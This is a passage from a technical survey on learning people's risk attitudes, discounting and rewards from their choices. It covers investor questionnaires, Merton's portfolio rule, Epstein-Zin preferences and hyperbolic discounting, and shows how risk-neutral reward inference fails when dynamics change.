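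Without that distance, the learner can take a long time to rule out false candidates. Someone with Maria's costs but an α of 0.51 would disagree with her about whether to accept a certain loss of £1,000 or risk losing £2,000 only if the chance of the larger loss were between 25 and 25.5 per cent. Even the best question in that range produces a regret of about 0.005, so with k = 4 the learner would need about 150 answers to reduce the false candidate's weight to a twentieth of Maria's.

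A formula for the risk measure can replace the list. Suppose the learner knows that the investor uses CVaR, but not α or the middle cost c. When both probabilities are small, α cancels and the investor is indifferent at q = cp. When the middle loss is certain, the investor is indifferent at q = αc. About ten error-free answers locate each switching point closely, and the two points together give c and α. But a general g is a whole curve, and infinitely many curves fit any finite set of answers.

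In a revised version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues prove that with well-designed questions, the error in a single-choice setting shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of questions. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many questions. They report satisfactory accuracy in simulations with fewer than 50 questions. For the repeated-choice setting, they claim only that the parameters are identifiable and don't give a rate at which the error shrinks.

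They also show that one question can be enough if the cost function is known and the question has enough options and outcomes. To separate L risk measures, the investor needs a menu of L options with up to 2L + 1 outcomes. For 36 candidates, the investor would have to choose among 36 options with as many as 73 outcomes, which nobody could do reliably.

### Investors who sometimes answer wrongly

Cheng and colleagues' guarantees require the investor to choose the best action every time. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) allow for mistakes in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume only that the investor picks the preferred option on each question with probability at least P̄, where P̄ is above one half. The probability can vary from question to question.

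They also allow a wider class of risk attitudes, in which g need not be concave or even increasing. This class includes investors who look at a single quantile of the loss, like the football coaches in Sandholtz and colleagues' model, and investors who care only about how spread out the losses are.

Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can always tell two distortion functions apart unless one is a multiple of the other. A multiple changes every risk by the same factor, so it never changes a choice. The proof describes an investment by its quantile function, which lists the losses from best to worst. The risk is a weighted sum of these losses, with weights set by the distortion function g. If two sets of weights are not multiples of each other, some change to the losses lowers one sum and raises the other. The learner can apply this change to an investment whose quantile function rises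 steeply enough that the losses stay in order. An investor with one of the distortion functions will then prefer the original investment, and an investor with the other will prefer the changed version.

Their sample question shows how this looks in practice. The investor sees two portfolios, each with 11 points from its quantile function. These are three of the points:

| Cumulative probability | Loss on portfolio A | Loss on portfolio B |
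|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 13 | 10 |

An investor who minimises the 90 per cent quantile prefers A. If we draw straight lines between the points, the mean of the worst tenth is 11 for A and 9.75 for B. An investor who minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 therefore prefers B.

The losses are amounts of money, and the risk measure applies to them directly, so the learner assumes the cost function and infers only the risk attitude. It could describe Maria correctly, but it cannot represent Tom's squared costs. If its questions to Tom covered only gambles between one loss and nothing, Sofia's √p would fit every answer, and the learner would wrongly report that Tom distorts probabilities. The study of football coaches had the same problem.

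### An exponential rate with a very small constant

After each answer, Liu and colleagues' learner checks which candidates predicted it. With their learning rate κ = 0.2, the weight of a candidate that predicted the answer rises by a factor of about 1.22 relative to one that did not, however close the choice was. The learner then usually asks the question that best separates the two leading candidates. With a small probability ε, it picks a random pair to separate instead, so that it keeps testing all the candidates.

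They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight left on false candidates after m questions is at most

(L − 1) · exp(−(2P̄ − 1)κπ₀m + 2κ√(2m·a_m)), with π₀ = 2ε/(L(L − 1))

where L is the number of candidates and a_m grows only with the logarithm of m. The first term in the exponent eventually dominates, so the weight on false candidates falls exponentially.

This rate and 1/√N measure different things, although this one sounds much better. It describes how quickly the learner becomes sure of an entry on a finite list, while 1/√N describes how quickly an estimate approaches the truth. Liu and colleagues call the two methods complementary because Cheng and colleagues infer more parts of the model.

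The constant in the exponent is also tiny, because the proof counts only random questions that happen to target the true candidate and one particular rival. The simulations use 19 candidates and ε = 0.01, so π₀ is about 0.00006. For an investor who answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and with δ = 0.05, the bound is uninformative until the learner has asked roughly 200 billion questions. Even if every pair were chosen at random, the learner would have to ask about 14 million. The theorem shows that the learner will eventually identify the true candidate, but the evidence that it can do so in a reasonable time comes from the simulations.

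Liu and colleagues built questions from the past returns of 100 large American companies and simulated the investors who answered them. An investor who was right 90 per cent of the time gave quick and steady results, but one who was right only 60 per cent of the time needed about 100 questions for a preliminary identification. That result is fragile, because even if all 100 questions separated the truth from one particular rival, the rival would still be ahead by chance about 2 per cent of the time, and there are 18 rivals.

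When the true risk measure was not on the list, the learner again selected a similar one. For example, it identified an investor who minimised the mean of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes as one who minimised the mean of the worst 10 per cent. This mistake could be costly for someone worried about rare disasters.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, as candidates of broadly similar shape get closer together, the highest possible distinguishing power falls with the square of the distance between them. Questions that separate similar investors are therefore close calls for at least one of them, and people are most likely to answer close calls at random. This is a good reason to keep the candidates well apart, but the learner can then report only a rough type, such as conservative or aggressive, which may be enough for many advisers.

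### Choosing what the car in front does

A driver can also answer a designed question by how they drive. Chen and colleagues' learner controls the leading car and tries to cut the risk envelope from directions it has not yet explored. Each cut is perpendicular to the vector of costs that the driver faces under the possible manoeuvres. Before the leader moves, the learner simulates the costs after each manoeuvre and compares the resulting cuts with earlier ones that removed something. It then picks a manoeuvre at random, giving higher probabilities to those likely to produce new directions. It cannot simply choose the best manoeuvre, because the cut also depends on the driver's next action, which is unknown, so when choosing it assumes that the driver might take any possible action.

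The simulations that showed faster and more consistent learning used six artificial experts, with 30 runs of 100 steps for each. These simulations gave the learner the costs, but in the driving task it first had to infer them from the react phases. Chen and colleagues note that the envelope depends heavily on getting these costs right, but their design rule is based only on gaining new information about the envelope.

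With human drivers, the researchers only calculated afterwards what the rule would have chosen at the moment that revealed most about one participant. The rule would have made the leader accelerate with a probability of 0.42, and the actual setting was about 0.4. This is weak evidence that the rule would have helped.

### What the learner must control, and what people can answer

| | Cheng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
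|---|---|---|---|
| The learner controls | All outcome probabilities | Which two portfolios to compare | The leading car's manoeuvre |
| The learner is given | A list of candidates | The losses and a list of risk measures | The manoeuvres and the form of the costs |
| The learner infers | Costs, risk measure and discount factor | Risk measure | Risk envelope, and costs in the driving task |
| The subjects | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated experts and human drivers |

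The theorems of Cheng and colleagues require the most control, since the learner must be free to set any probabilities it likes. A learner can easily do this in a questionnaire but not on a road, where physics limits what can happen. Cheng and colleagues list limited influence over the environment as a subject for future work.

Unlike the driving studies, a questionnaire can also state the odds, so a client who believes them won't have the kind of mistaken belief that may have made driver 2 look cautious. But the client has to understand the odds. A choice between a 50 per cent chance of losing £1,000 and a 20 per cent chance of losing £2,000 is easy to read, but the sample question about portfolios contains 22 losses, and a tired client may just compare the largest ones. Such a client would choose B consistently, and the learner would treat that as a risk attitude. The noise model doesn't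 help here, because it assumes that correct answers are more common than mistakes on every question.

The repeated version is even more demanding. With three states and two actions, the client would have to study 18 transition probabilities and then say what they would do in each state for the rest of time. An adviser who wanted to know a client's discount factor would do better to ask directly about a few risk-free payments on different dates. Questions about risk could then focus on the costs and the risk measure, with only a few round numbers. But neither study of investors included answers from real people, so we don't know whether such answers would predict what clients do with their own money.

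## Investors observed saving and investing

An adviser can also learn from what clients already do with their money. The simplest clue is how they divide their savings between stocks and safe assets.

### Merton's rule

In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how an investor with the power utility function x^(1−A)/(1−A) should make this division. A is the parameter we called ω in the choice between $5 and a gamble on $60, and economists call it relative risk aversion. Let m be the excess return, meaning how much more the investor expects to earn on stocks than on a safe asset, and let σ be the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly return on stocks. Over a short time, holding a share α of wealth in stocks adds αm to expected growth, and the risk costs the investor the equivalent of Aα²σ²/2. The best share is therefore

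α = m/(Aσ²)

In Merton's portfolio model, an investor with constant relative risk aversion keeps a share of their wealth in stocks that doesn't depend on how rich they are or how long they plan to invest. If stocks have an expected excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, an investor who keeps half their wealth in stocks has a risk aversion of 0.05/(0.5 × 0.2²) = 2.5.

This calculation assumes that the investor expects 5 per cent. An investor with a risk aversion of 1 would also hold half their wealth in stocks if they expected only 2 per cent, because 0.02/(1 × 0.04) is one half, or if they expected 5 per cent but thought volatility was about 32 per cent.

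When people steered a ball, a change in the noise separated risk aversion from the penalty for a miss. For investors, a known change in volatility doesn't separate risk aversion from mistaken beliefs about returns, because the share in stocks multiplied by the variance equals m/A at every volatility. A change in the excess return may separate them, depending on the kind of mistake the investor makes. Suppose the true excess return rises to 8 per cent. An investor with a risk aversion of 2.5 and correct beliefs now holds 80 per cent in stocks. An investor with a risk aversion of 1 who always underestimates the excess return by three percentage points would want to borrow to hold 125 per cent. But if that investor always expected 40 per cent of the true figure, they would also hold 80 per cent, and the two investors would still be indistinguishable.

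The learner may not know the true excess return either. If returns are independent from year to year, the average over a century of data has a standard error of two percentage points. With an estimate of 5 per cent, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1 to 9 per cent. An investor who holds half their wealth in stocks could then have a risk aversion between 0.5 and 4.5, even if their beliefs about the return are correct. An adviser would do better to ask clients what return they expect, or to use designed questions that state the odds.

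### Two utilities and a discounting scheme

Clients also decide how much to spend, and this provides evidence about their patience. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, study a client who continually chooses a share α of wealth X to hold in stocks and a rate of spending c, in order to maximise

E[∫₀ᵀ β_t U₁(c_t) dt + β_T U₂(X_T)]

U₁ is the utility of spending and U₂ is the utility of the wealth left at the final date T. The weight β_t, between 0 and 1, measures how much the client cares about date t. It doesn't have to decline steadily, and could rise in the years when a child goes to university.

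Utility here applies to each moment's spending and to final wealth, rather than to the sum of the rewards as in Lazzati and Metelli's model. The client maximises the expected total of these utilities. In the terms used so far, β_t U₁(c_t) is the reward and the client is risk-neutral about the return. The client's caution comes entirely from the curvature of the reward, as in pair B of the four-prize gambles.

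Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the client's plan determines U₁, U₂ and the discounting scheme, up to a change of units and added constants. The proof recovers them in order:

1. The share held in stocks at the final date gives U₂. Merton's rule, applied separately at each level of wealth x, gives the relative risk aversion there as m/(σ²α). Together these values determine the shape of U₂.
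2. Spending at the final date gives U₁. The client spends until another pound spent is worth as much as another pound kept, so U₁′(c) = U₂′(x).
3. Spending at earlier dates gives the discounting scheme. An extra pound of wealth at date t is worth β_t U₁′(c) to the client. Under an optimal plan this value falls, on average, at the rate of interest. The learner already knows U₁, so it can work out how β_t must change to make this true.

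Theorem 2 covers a client who invests forever, so there is no final wealth and no U₂. The learner then has to find the curve of U₁ by combining investment with spending:

m/(σ²α) = (relative risk aversion over spending) × (percentage rise in spending when wealth rises by 1 per cent)

Our investor holds half their wealth in stocks. If they always spend the same fraction of their total wealth, their risk aversion over spending is 2.5. If their spending rises by only 0.5 per cent when their wealth rises by 1 per cent, their risk aversion over spending is 5.

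Both theorems require the plan to be smooth and the share in stocks to be strictly inside the allowed limits. A client who is not allowed to borrow and has everything in stocks might want to hold more, so a share at a limit reveals only an inequality. The rate of spending must be below total wealth. At the final date in Theorem 1, or at some date in Theorem 2, the client must spend a different amount at every level of wealth, because otherwise the learner couldn't match spending to wealth. Theorem 1 also requires that the plan at the final date not depend on the discount weight.

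The last condition is that the client's investing and spending imply the same rate at which extra wealth loses value to them as they get richer. The learner can check this, and a client who doesn't meet the condition doesn't fit the model.

Cao, Wu and Xu also require the utilities to stay bounded as spending or wealth approaches zero. This excludes every power utility with a risk aversion of 1 or more, including our investor's. With an excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, anyone with a constant risk aversion below 1 would borrow to hold more than 125 per cent of their wealth in stocks. The formulas above don't use this restriction, so it may be removable.

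The assumptions about data are harder to relax. The learner is given the client's whole plan, for every date, level of wealth and discount weight, while a real client follows a single path. The formulas also contain m and σ, so the learner must know what the client believes about the market. If it sets m to 5 per cent for a client who expects 2 per cent, every estimate of relative risk aversion is 2.5 times the true value.

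### Why a risky market helps

Suppose there are no stocks, and the only investment is a safe account that pays 2 per cent. The client has a constant discount rate δ, so β_t falls by that percentage each year. For a client with power utility, spending then grows at a rate g with

A·g = 2% − δ

A client whose spending falls by 1 per cent a year could have a risk aversion of 0.5 and a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, or a risk aversion of 2.5 and a discount rate of 4.5 per cent. Either way, the client spends 3 per cent of their wealth each year, so their behaviour is identical. Cao, Wu and Xu cite Cox, Hobson and Obłój, who found that infinitely many utility functions produce a given pattern of consumption when nothing is random.

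In a risky market, the client also chooses how much to hold in stocks. This choice reveals A, and spending then reveals δ. The method works only if the market rewards risk, because if the excess return were zero, every risk-averse client would hold no stocks.

### What the simulations show

For their numerical examples, Cao, Wu and Xu switch to discrete time steps, softmax choice and an ordinary discount factor. The learner searches for the discount factor and utility parameters that make the client's behaviour most probable.

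They prove that, at the true parameters, the likelihood is flat and doesn't curve upwards in any direction. Encouragingly, this holds even if the learner weights the observations with a different discount factor from the client's. But the result does not show that the parameters are identifiable. If a change in impatience exactly offset a change in the utility function, the likelihood would stay the same when both changed together, and the theorem would still be true.

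In the first example, the client has utility 1 − exp(−2c) and a discount factor of 0.3, and chooses both investments and spending. There are 10 levels of wealth and 50 possible actions. The learner starts with wrong values for both parameters and finds the right ones within 100 steps.

The second client only invests, in a market where the return and volatility of stocks depend on a factor that the client can't insure against. The learner again finds the right parameters, but takes up to 1,500 steps. Cao, Wu and Xu explain that impatience has less effect on this client's behaviour. The first client has to choose between spending now and later, whereas the second always wants more wealth. This supports the idea that a client's spending is the main evidence of their patience.

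These tests of the search method use very small problems in which the learner has the correct model, and no real investors took part. The model restricts the exponents in the utility function to between 0 and 1, but the simulation of the second client uses an exponent of 3 on wealth, which makes the client risk-seeking. The plots of the likelihood vary one parameter at a time and hold the others at their true values, so they could not reveal a trade-off between parameters.

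### One curve for two attitudes

Suppose someone's utility is the square root of what they spend each year. They would rather spend £100 in each of two years than £150 in one and £50 in the other, because 10 + 10 is more than 12.2 + 7.1. For the same reason, they would rather have £100 for sure this year than a coin flip between £150 and £50. The model treats the two cases alike because it averages the same curve over years and over the outcomes of a coin flip. But a person could easily dislike gambling and not mind spending less in one year and more in the next.

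Economists measure willingness to shift spending between years by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ. It is the number of percentage points by which planned spending growth rises when the interest rate rises by one point. With a power utility for each year's spending, ψ is always 1/A, so anyone with high risk aversion A must also be reluctant to shift spending between years.

Kihlstrom and Mirman showed in 1974 how to separate the two attitudes by applying a second utility function to the total:

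E[U(u(c₁) + γu(c₂) + …)]

This is the model we began with, where the reward is u(c). Making U more concave therefore adds risk aversion without changing choices between plans whose outcomes are certain. One drawback is that past spending can affect the next choice, as winnings did for the expert in pair A.

Epstein and Zin avoided this in 1989 by defining value backwards from the future. The value of being at one date is

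V = [(1 − γ)c^(1−1/ψ) + γM^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)), with M = (E[V′^(1−A)])^(1/(1−A))

where V′ is the value at the next date and M is the certain value that the person would accept in place of it. A controls how they average over chance and ψ controls how they trade now against later. If ψ = 1/A, choices are the same as in the standard model.

In Merton's market, an investor with these preferences still holds m/(Aσ²) in stocks. The fraction of wealth they spend each year is

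ψδ + (1 − ψ)(interest rate + m²/(2Aσ²))

The second bracket is the return on their portfolio after an allowance for risk. These four investors all face a true excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent:

| | Expected excess return | A | ψ | Discount rate δ | Share in stocks | Spending at 2% interest | Spending at 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2% | 50% | 2.75% | 3.95% |
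| Paul | 2% | 1 | 1 | 2.75% | 50% | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| Leila | 5% | 2.5 | 1 | 2.75% | 50% | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| Omar | 2% | 1 | 0.4 | 3.1% | 50% | 2.75% | 3.95% |

At an interest rate of 2 per cent, an observer could not tell Ingrid and Paul apart by their behaviour. If a learner assumes that Paul shares Ingrid's beliefs, it will get both his risk aversion and his discount rate wrong.

A change in interest rates reveals ψ, but a learner can infer something about beliefs from it only if ψ really is 1/A, as in the standard model. Only Ingrid and Paul fit that model. A learner that uses it could tell them apart by waiting for rates to rise, because Ingrid would spend more and Paul would not, and so seem to separate risk aversion from beliefs. The same test would mislead the learner about Leila, who has Ingrid's beliefs and risk aversion but behaves like Paul at both interest rates, and about Omar,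 who has Paul's beliefs and risk aversion but behaves like Ingrid.

### Discount rates in a Danish experiment

A mistaken assumption about risk aversion can also distort estimates of patience. Suppose a woman is indifferent between £100 today and £125 in a year. If each pound is worth the same to her, her discount rate is 25 per cent. If her utility is the square root of the payment, £125 gives her only 11.8 per cent more utility than £100, so her discount rate is 11.8 per cent.

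According to *Heterogeneous risk and time preferences*, researchers began to measure risk aversion and impatience together because they suspected that assuming risk neutrality made people look too impatient. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) asked a sample of Danish adults to choose between lotteries from a list, and between a sum of money soon and a larger one later. The lottery choices provided evidence about the curvature of the utility function, which the researchers used to interpret the choices over time. They estimated both risk aversion and impatience by maximum likelihood, in a model where people weigh long-run plans against short-run temptation.

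Andersen and colleagues estimated a discount rate of about 25 per cent a year when they assumed risk neutrality, and about 10 per cent when they estimated risk aversion as well. They consider the lower rates more reasonable, and these are closer to the interest rates people pay on loans or earn on savings.

The size of the correction also depends on assumptions about what people do with the money and how noise enters the model. If the woman already spends £40 on the day and would spend the whole payment on top of it, the square-root utility implies a discount rate of 18 per cent instead of 12. Apesteguia and Ballester estimated the average risk aversion of this experiment's 253 participants at 0.66 or 0.75, depending on where the noise entered. For the woman, without other spending, these figures give discount rates of about 8 and 6 per cent respectively.

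A more basic assumption is that the curve that explains choices between lotteries also applies to guaranteed payments at different dates. If the woman resembles the expert in pair B, her reward is the square root of the money and the correction is right. If she resembles the expert in pair A, her reward is the money itself and she dislikes risk in the total. She would then make the same choices between lotteries, but her discount rate really would be 25 per cent. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger avoided this assumption by estimating the curve from how people divided money between two dates. They found much less curvature than lotteries usually suggest, which suggests that a correction based on lotteries may be too large.

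### Clients who change their minds

A constant discount rate implies that a client who prefers one plan to another today will still prefer it tomorrow, if nothing else changes. Psychologists often find that people don't behave this way. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t periods away has weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly as t grows.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. The reward is −1 for joining, −16 for exercising in the next period, and 30 for the benefit in the period after that. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

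Their behavior depends on how they deal with this change. A *resolute* person follows the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person joins but then goes home instead of exercising, and a *sophisticated* person foresees that they would do the same and never joins. A learner that assumes a constant discount rate can explain the naive person's behavior only by inferring that they like having a membership they don't use.

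The client in Cao, Wu and Xu's model can have almost any pattern of discount weights, but each weight depends on the calendar date, not on the delay from the present. The client therefore has no reason to abandon a plan as time passes, and is resolute in Skalse and Abate's terms. Cao, Wu and Xu's theorems don't cover a naive client who keeps planning to start saving next year.

Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows the discount function, and study what softmax behaviour reveals about the reward in environments where every episode ends. For both naive and sophisticated people, behaviour leaves one number per state in the reward undetermined, as it does for risk-neutral experts with a constant discount rate. Skalse and Abate also prove that in almost any such environment, every reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but leads to a different best policy under a constant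 discount rate, unless that rate weights the next period as the person does.

Suppose a client with k = 1 is considering a savings plan. If the plan costs 6 now and brings a benefit of 10 in a year, the client values it at −6 + 5 = −1. If it costs 1 and brings no benefit, the client also values it at −1, so they turn it down equally often in both cases. An adviser who wants to correct for the client's short-sightedness might use a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the plan worth 3 in the first case and −1 in the second. The adviser therefore can't tell from the client's behaviour whether to recommend the plan.

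Cao, Wu and Xu can infer more than this because they assume that the reward depends only on the amount spent, through the same function U₁ at every date. By contrast, Skalse and Abate allow each action in each state to have its own reward. The stricter assumption is often reasonable for money. But if a client needs more money in some years, for a child or an illness, the learner will treat the need as a change in how much the client cares about those years.

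## A risk-neutral reward moved to new dynamics

A learner could ignore risk attitudes, fit a risk-neutral reward and check that it predicts what the expert does. This check proves very little in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, because a risk-neutral reward can fit the behaviour that nearly any attitude to risk produces, as long as the dynamics stay the same. The mistake shows up when someone uses the reward under new dynamics.

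### Why a good fit is no evidence of risk neutrality

An expert who always takes the same action in the same state can be modelled as risk-neutral, whatever their attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every such policy is optimal for some ordinary reward function. The simplest example is Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function, which gives a reward of 1 for taking the action the expert would take.

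Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that noisy behaviour can be fitted too, because any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the softmax policy of a risk-neutral expert with some reward. A risk-neutral model can therefore fail to fit such a policy only if the model is restricted in some way. In the driving studies, the reward had to be a weighted sum of a few features, so the risk-neutral model could do worse than the model it was compared with. Leaving past winnings out of the state is another restriction, because no reward defined on such states can reproduce the behaviour of someone who gambles only after a win.

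Even a reward that perfectly reproduces the expert's choices may not rank the alternatives as the expert does. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate show that when an expert collects discounted rewards forever, no ordinary reward function ranks all policies in the same order as a curved utility of the return. A learned reward can therefore put the right policy first but the others in the wrong order, which matters when new dynamics make that first policy a poor choice.

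### A route that may be blocked

Suppose an expert ranks options by the mean of the worst 20 per cent of returns, which is CVaR at α = 0.2 applied to returns instead of costs. The expert can accept a sure reward or take a route that pays 10 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked. If the probability p of a blockage is 0.1, the worst 20 per cent of cases are half blocked and half open, so the route is worth 5 to the expert. For any p up to 0.2 its value is

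(p × 0 + (0.2 − p) × 10)/0.2 = 10 − 50p

A risk-neutral learner observes these choices. It is given the sure rewards and the reward of 10 for an open route, and must infer f, the reward for a blocked one. It values the route at 10(1 − p) + f·p. When f is −40, this value equals 10 − 50p and correctly predicts every choice for p up to 0.2.

Each value of p is a separate environment, so the learner has passed a much harder test than fitting the expert's behavior in one environment. For risk-neutral experts, a second environment could remove the ambiguity in the reward. Here the inferred reward is −40 in every environment, but the true reward is 0.

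Then a storm raises p to 0.9, and the only alternative to the route is a sure loss of 5. The route is now blocked in all of the worst 20 per cent of cases, so the expert values it at 0 and takes it. The learner values it at 1 − 36 = −35 and accepts the loss of 5 instead. It would accept a sure loss of almost 35 to avoid a route on which it cannot lose anything, which nobody who prefers more to less would do, however much they dislike risk.

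The −40 comes from CVaR multiplying the probability of bad outcomes by up to 1/α, which is 5 here. The expert treats a blockage as five times as likely as it is and uses the true loss, which is 10 relative to an open route. The learner uses the true probability and a loss five times as large, or 50. Their expected losses are equal until p reaches 0.2. Beyond that point, the expert already treats a blockage as certain, so its expected loss stays at 10 while the learner's keeps growing with p.

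More demonstrations would not have exposed the mistake if the alternatives were all sure gains, because above p = 0.2 the expert and the learner both refuse the route. Demonstrations where the alternative is a sure loss could expose it. If the expert takes the route at p = 0.3 rather than lose 1, then 7 + 0.3f must be at least −1, so f must be at least −26.7. That contradicts f = −40 and would show that the learner's model was wrong. But people seldom demonstrate how they choose between bad options, and a machine may face those choices in an emergency.

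The learner need not get the risk attitude exactly right. Suppose it assumes the expert looks at the worst fraction α of returns, where α is at least 0.2. The choices for p up to 0.2 then imply f = 10 − 50α.

| Fraction of returns the learner assumes | Inferred reward for a blocked route | Value of the route at p = 0.9 | Choice against a sure loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent (correct) | 0 | 0 | Takes the route |
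| 25 per cent | −2.5 | −2.5 | Takes the route |
| 50 per cent | −15 | −15 | Pays 5 |
| 100 per cent (risk-neutral) | −40 | −35 | Pays 5 |

All four rows fit the demonstrations perfectly. They belong to the same feasible set, in which a harsher reward makes up for weaker risk aversion.

### Risks that add up

New dynamics can lead the learner to choose differently from the expert even if every probability stays within the range the learner has seen. Suppose the expert can take two routes in one episode, each blocked independently with probability 0.2. Both routes fail 4 per cent of the time and exactly one fails 32 per cent of the time, so the mean return over the worst 20 per cent of cases is 8. The learner values each route at 0 and therefore values the pair at 0. If the alternative is a sure return of 5, the expert takes the routes and the learner takes the 5.

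If one storm blocks both routes, the pair is worth 0 to the expert as well. The learner assigns the same value to both situations, because an expected sum doesn't depend on whether its parts fail together.

This can also make a learner too bold if it was trained where risks offset each other, because its reward will not capture how much the expert fears them happening at once. Suppose the learner had seen only pairs of independent routes, which this expert treats as worth 8. It would have scored a blockage at −20, because 2 × (8 − 4) = 8. When blockages start to coincide, it still values the pair at 8 and turns down the sure 5 that the expert would accept.

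### When the error does no harm

Suppose now that the expert maximises expected utility and receives a single reward at the end of each episode. The value of the route is then

(1 − p)·u(10) + p·u(0)

where u is the composite of reward and utility from the gambles on single prizes. This is a straight line in p all the way from 0 to 1. A risk-neutral learner that takes u for the reward will make the right choice at p = 0.9 and at any other probability. It is wrong about why the expert is cautious, but for predicting choices this makes no difference.

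The learner still has to define u over outcomes rather than actions, and it needs the value of u for every outcome that the new environment can produce.

Harm requires either a risk attitude that distorts probabilities, as CVaR does, or rewards that accumulate. Accumulation alone can cause harm, even under expected utility. Suppose an expert's utility is the square root of the return, and a learner has watched the expert choose between single payments and inferred a reward of √10 for an open route and 0 for a blocked one. Both now choose between the two independent routes and a sure payment of 16, which is also the average total return on the routes. The expert's expected utility is 3.87 for the routes and 4 for the sure payment, so the expert takes the sure payment. The learner adds its rewards and gets 5.06 for the routes, so it chooses the routes. It overvalues them because it counts both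 payments equally, while the expert's utility rises less with the second payment than with the first.

Costs also add up for the person steering a ball, which is why the risk-neutral reconstruction kept its old gain when the noise changed.

Lazzati and Metelli's enlarged state includes the reward collected so far. This can restore the harmless case by turning the whole episode into a single reward, but the learner can only keep the running total if it knows the reward. If it doesn't, it could record what has happened and learn a separate value for every possible record. With two possibilities for each route, two routes have four possible records and ten have 1,024, so the number of demonstrations required soon becomes impractical.

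### Robots among pedestrians

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (July 2026), Tung, Wu and colleagues compared a risk-neutral learner with one based on cumulative prospect theory. They used a simulated robot that has to find its way among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, crossings and open spaces. The robot chooses among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, they simulated 50 possible outcomes and described each outcome by five features: clearance from pedestrians, how far the robot makes people deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness of the path and collisions.

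Synthetic users compared pairs of actions, and noise made them sometimes prefer the worse one. All the users had the same reward weights, with the largest on progress (0.30) and collisions (−0.25). One user was risk-neutral. The other two followed prospect theory with these parameters:

| User | Exponents for gains and losses | Loss aversion λ | Probability parameters γ and δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard estimates from Tversky and Kahneman | 0.88 and 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.61 and 0.69 |
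| Strongly risk-sensitive | 0.80 and 0.80 | 3.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

The risk-neutral learner fitted only the reward weights, while the other fitted the weights and the prospect theory parameters together. Tung and colleagues then measured regret on new scenes and averaged it over five random seeds. Regret here is the value lost by taking the learned model's action instead of the user's own choice.

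With both risk-sensitive users, the prospect theory learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the risk-neutral learner's stayed higher. With the risk-neutral user, the risk-neutral learner had lower regret. Tung and colleagues explain that the prospect theory learner's extra parameters gave it flexibility it didn't need, so it used its data less efficiently. They plot these results without stating the values, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

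A rough calculation shows why the risk-neutral learner struggles. The weighting function is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), so the strongly risk-sensitive user treats a one-in-fifty chance of the worst outcome as nearly 14 per cent. If a collision is the only loss and we ignore the exponents, then with λ = 3 this user gives the collision about 21 times the weight a risk-neutral user would, and the learner has to account for all of that with a larger collision penalty. In a crowd where one action causes a collision half the time, the user gives the collision only about 2.6 times the risk-neutral weight, so the learned penalty would be eight times too large, the same error as in the blocked-route example but with a smoother distortion.

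Tung and colleagues did not test such a change. Their new scenes came from the same simulator, with pedestrians who follow the same rules. Low regret doesn't establish their claim that the learner can separate reward weights from risk sensitivity. In the blocked-route table, all four rows have zero regret for p up to 0.2, even though three of them contain the wrong reward. To support the claim, they would have to compare the estimated weights and parameters with the true ones, which would be easy because they chose the true ones themselves.

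Another gap between the experiment and its motivation concerns rare disasters, to which people give too much weight. With 50 simulated outcomes per action, an accident that happens once in 200 runs will be missing 78 per cent of the time. The study also used pairwise preferences instead of demonstrations, and synthetic users instead of people. A comparison between two selected actions is easier to interpret than a demonstration, where the learner sees only the action that the expert liked best. If people resemble the synthetic users, the result is good evidence that a wrong risk model does some harm even when the learner can ask for comparisons.

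### Theorems about wrong models of the expert

Risk neutrality is one of many false assumptions a learner can make about an expert. In their long paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate ask which of these assumptions are harmless. They call a learner's model robust to a kind of real behaviour if every reward the learner could infer from that behaviour has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter standard requires each such reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

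A learner that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any error in that assumption, by either standard. A learner that assumes softmax choice meets the stricter standard if its only mistake is about the temperature. It meets the weaker standard exactly when the expert takes every action with nonzero probability and gives the highest probability to the actions with the highest expected return.

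Skalse and Abate leave risk aversion and prospect theory to future work, but the last condition already excludes most risk-averse experts. The commuter who usually takes the train, although driving is quicker on average, does not satisfy it. A softmax learner would infer a reward that favours the train, which counts as an error because taking the train does not maximise the average true reward. But the commuter wants to take the train, so by the commuter's own standard the learner has made no mistake until the traffic changes.

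Skalse and Abate's theorems imply that even a risk-neutral expert's demonstrations can leave the reward badly underdetermined once traffic changes. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, when the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when the rankings are exact opposites. If the dynamics differ at all from those in the demonstrations, the feasible set contains rewards at distance 1 from each other. The same happens if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what comes next. A learner whose model of the expert has slightly wrong dynamics can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

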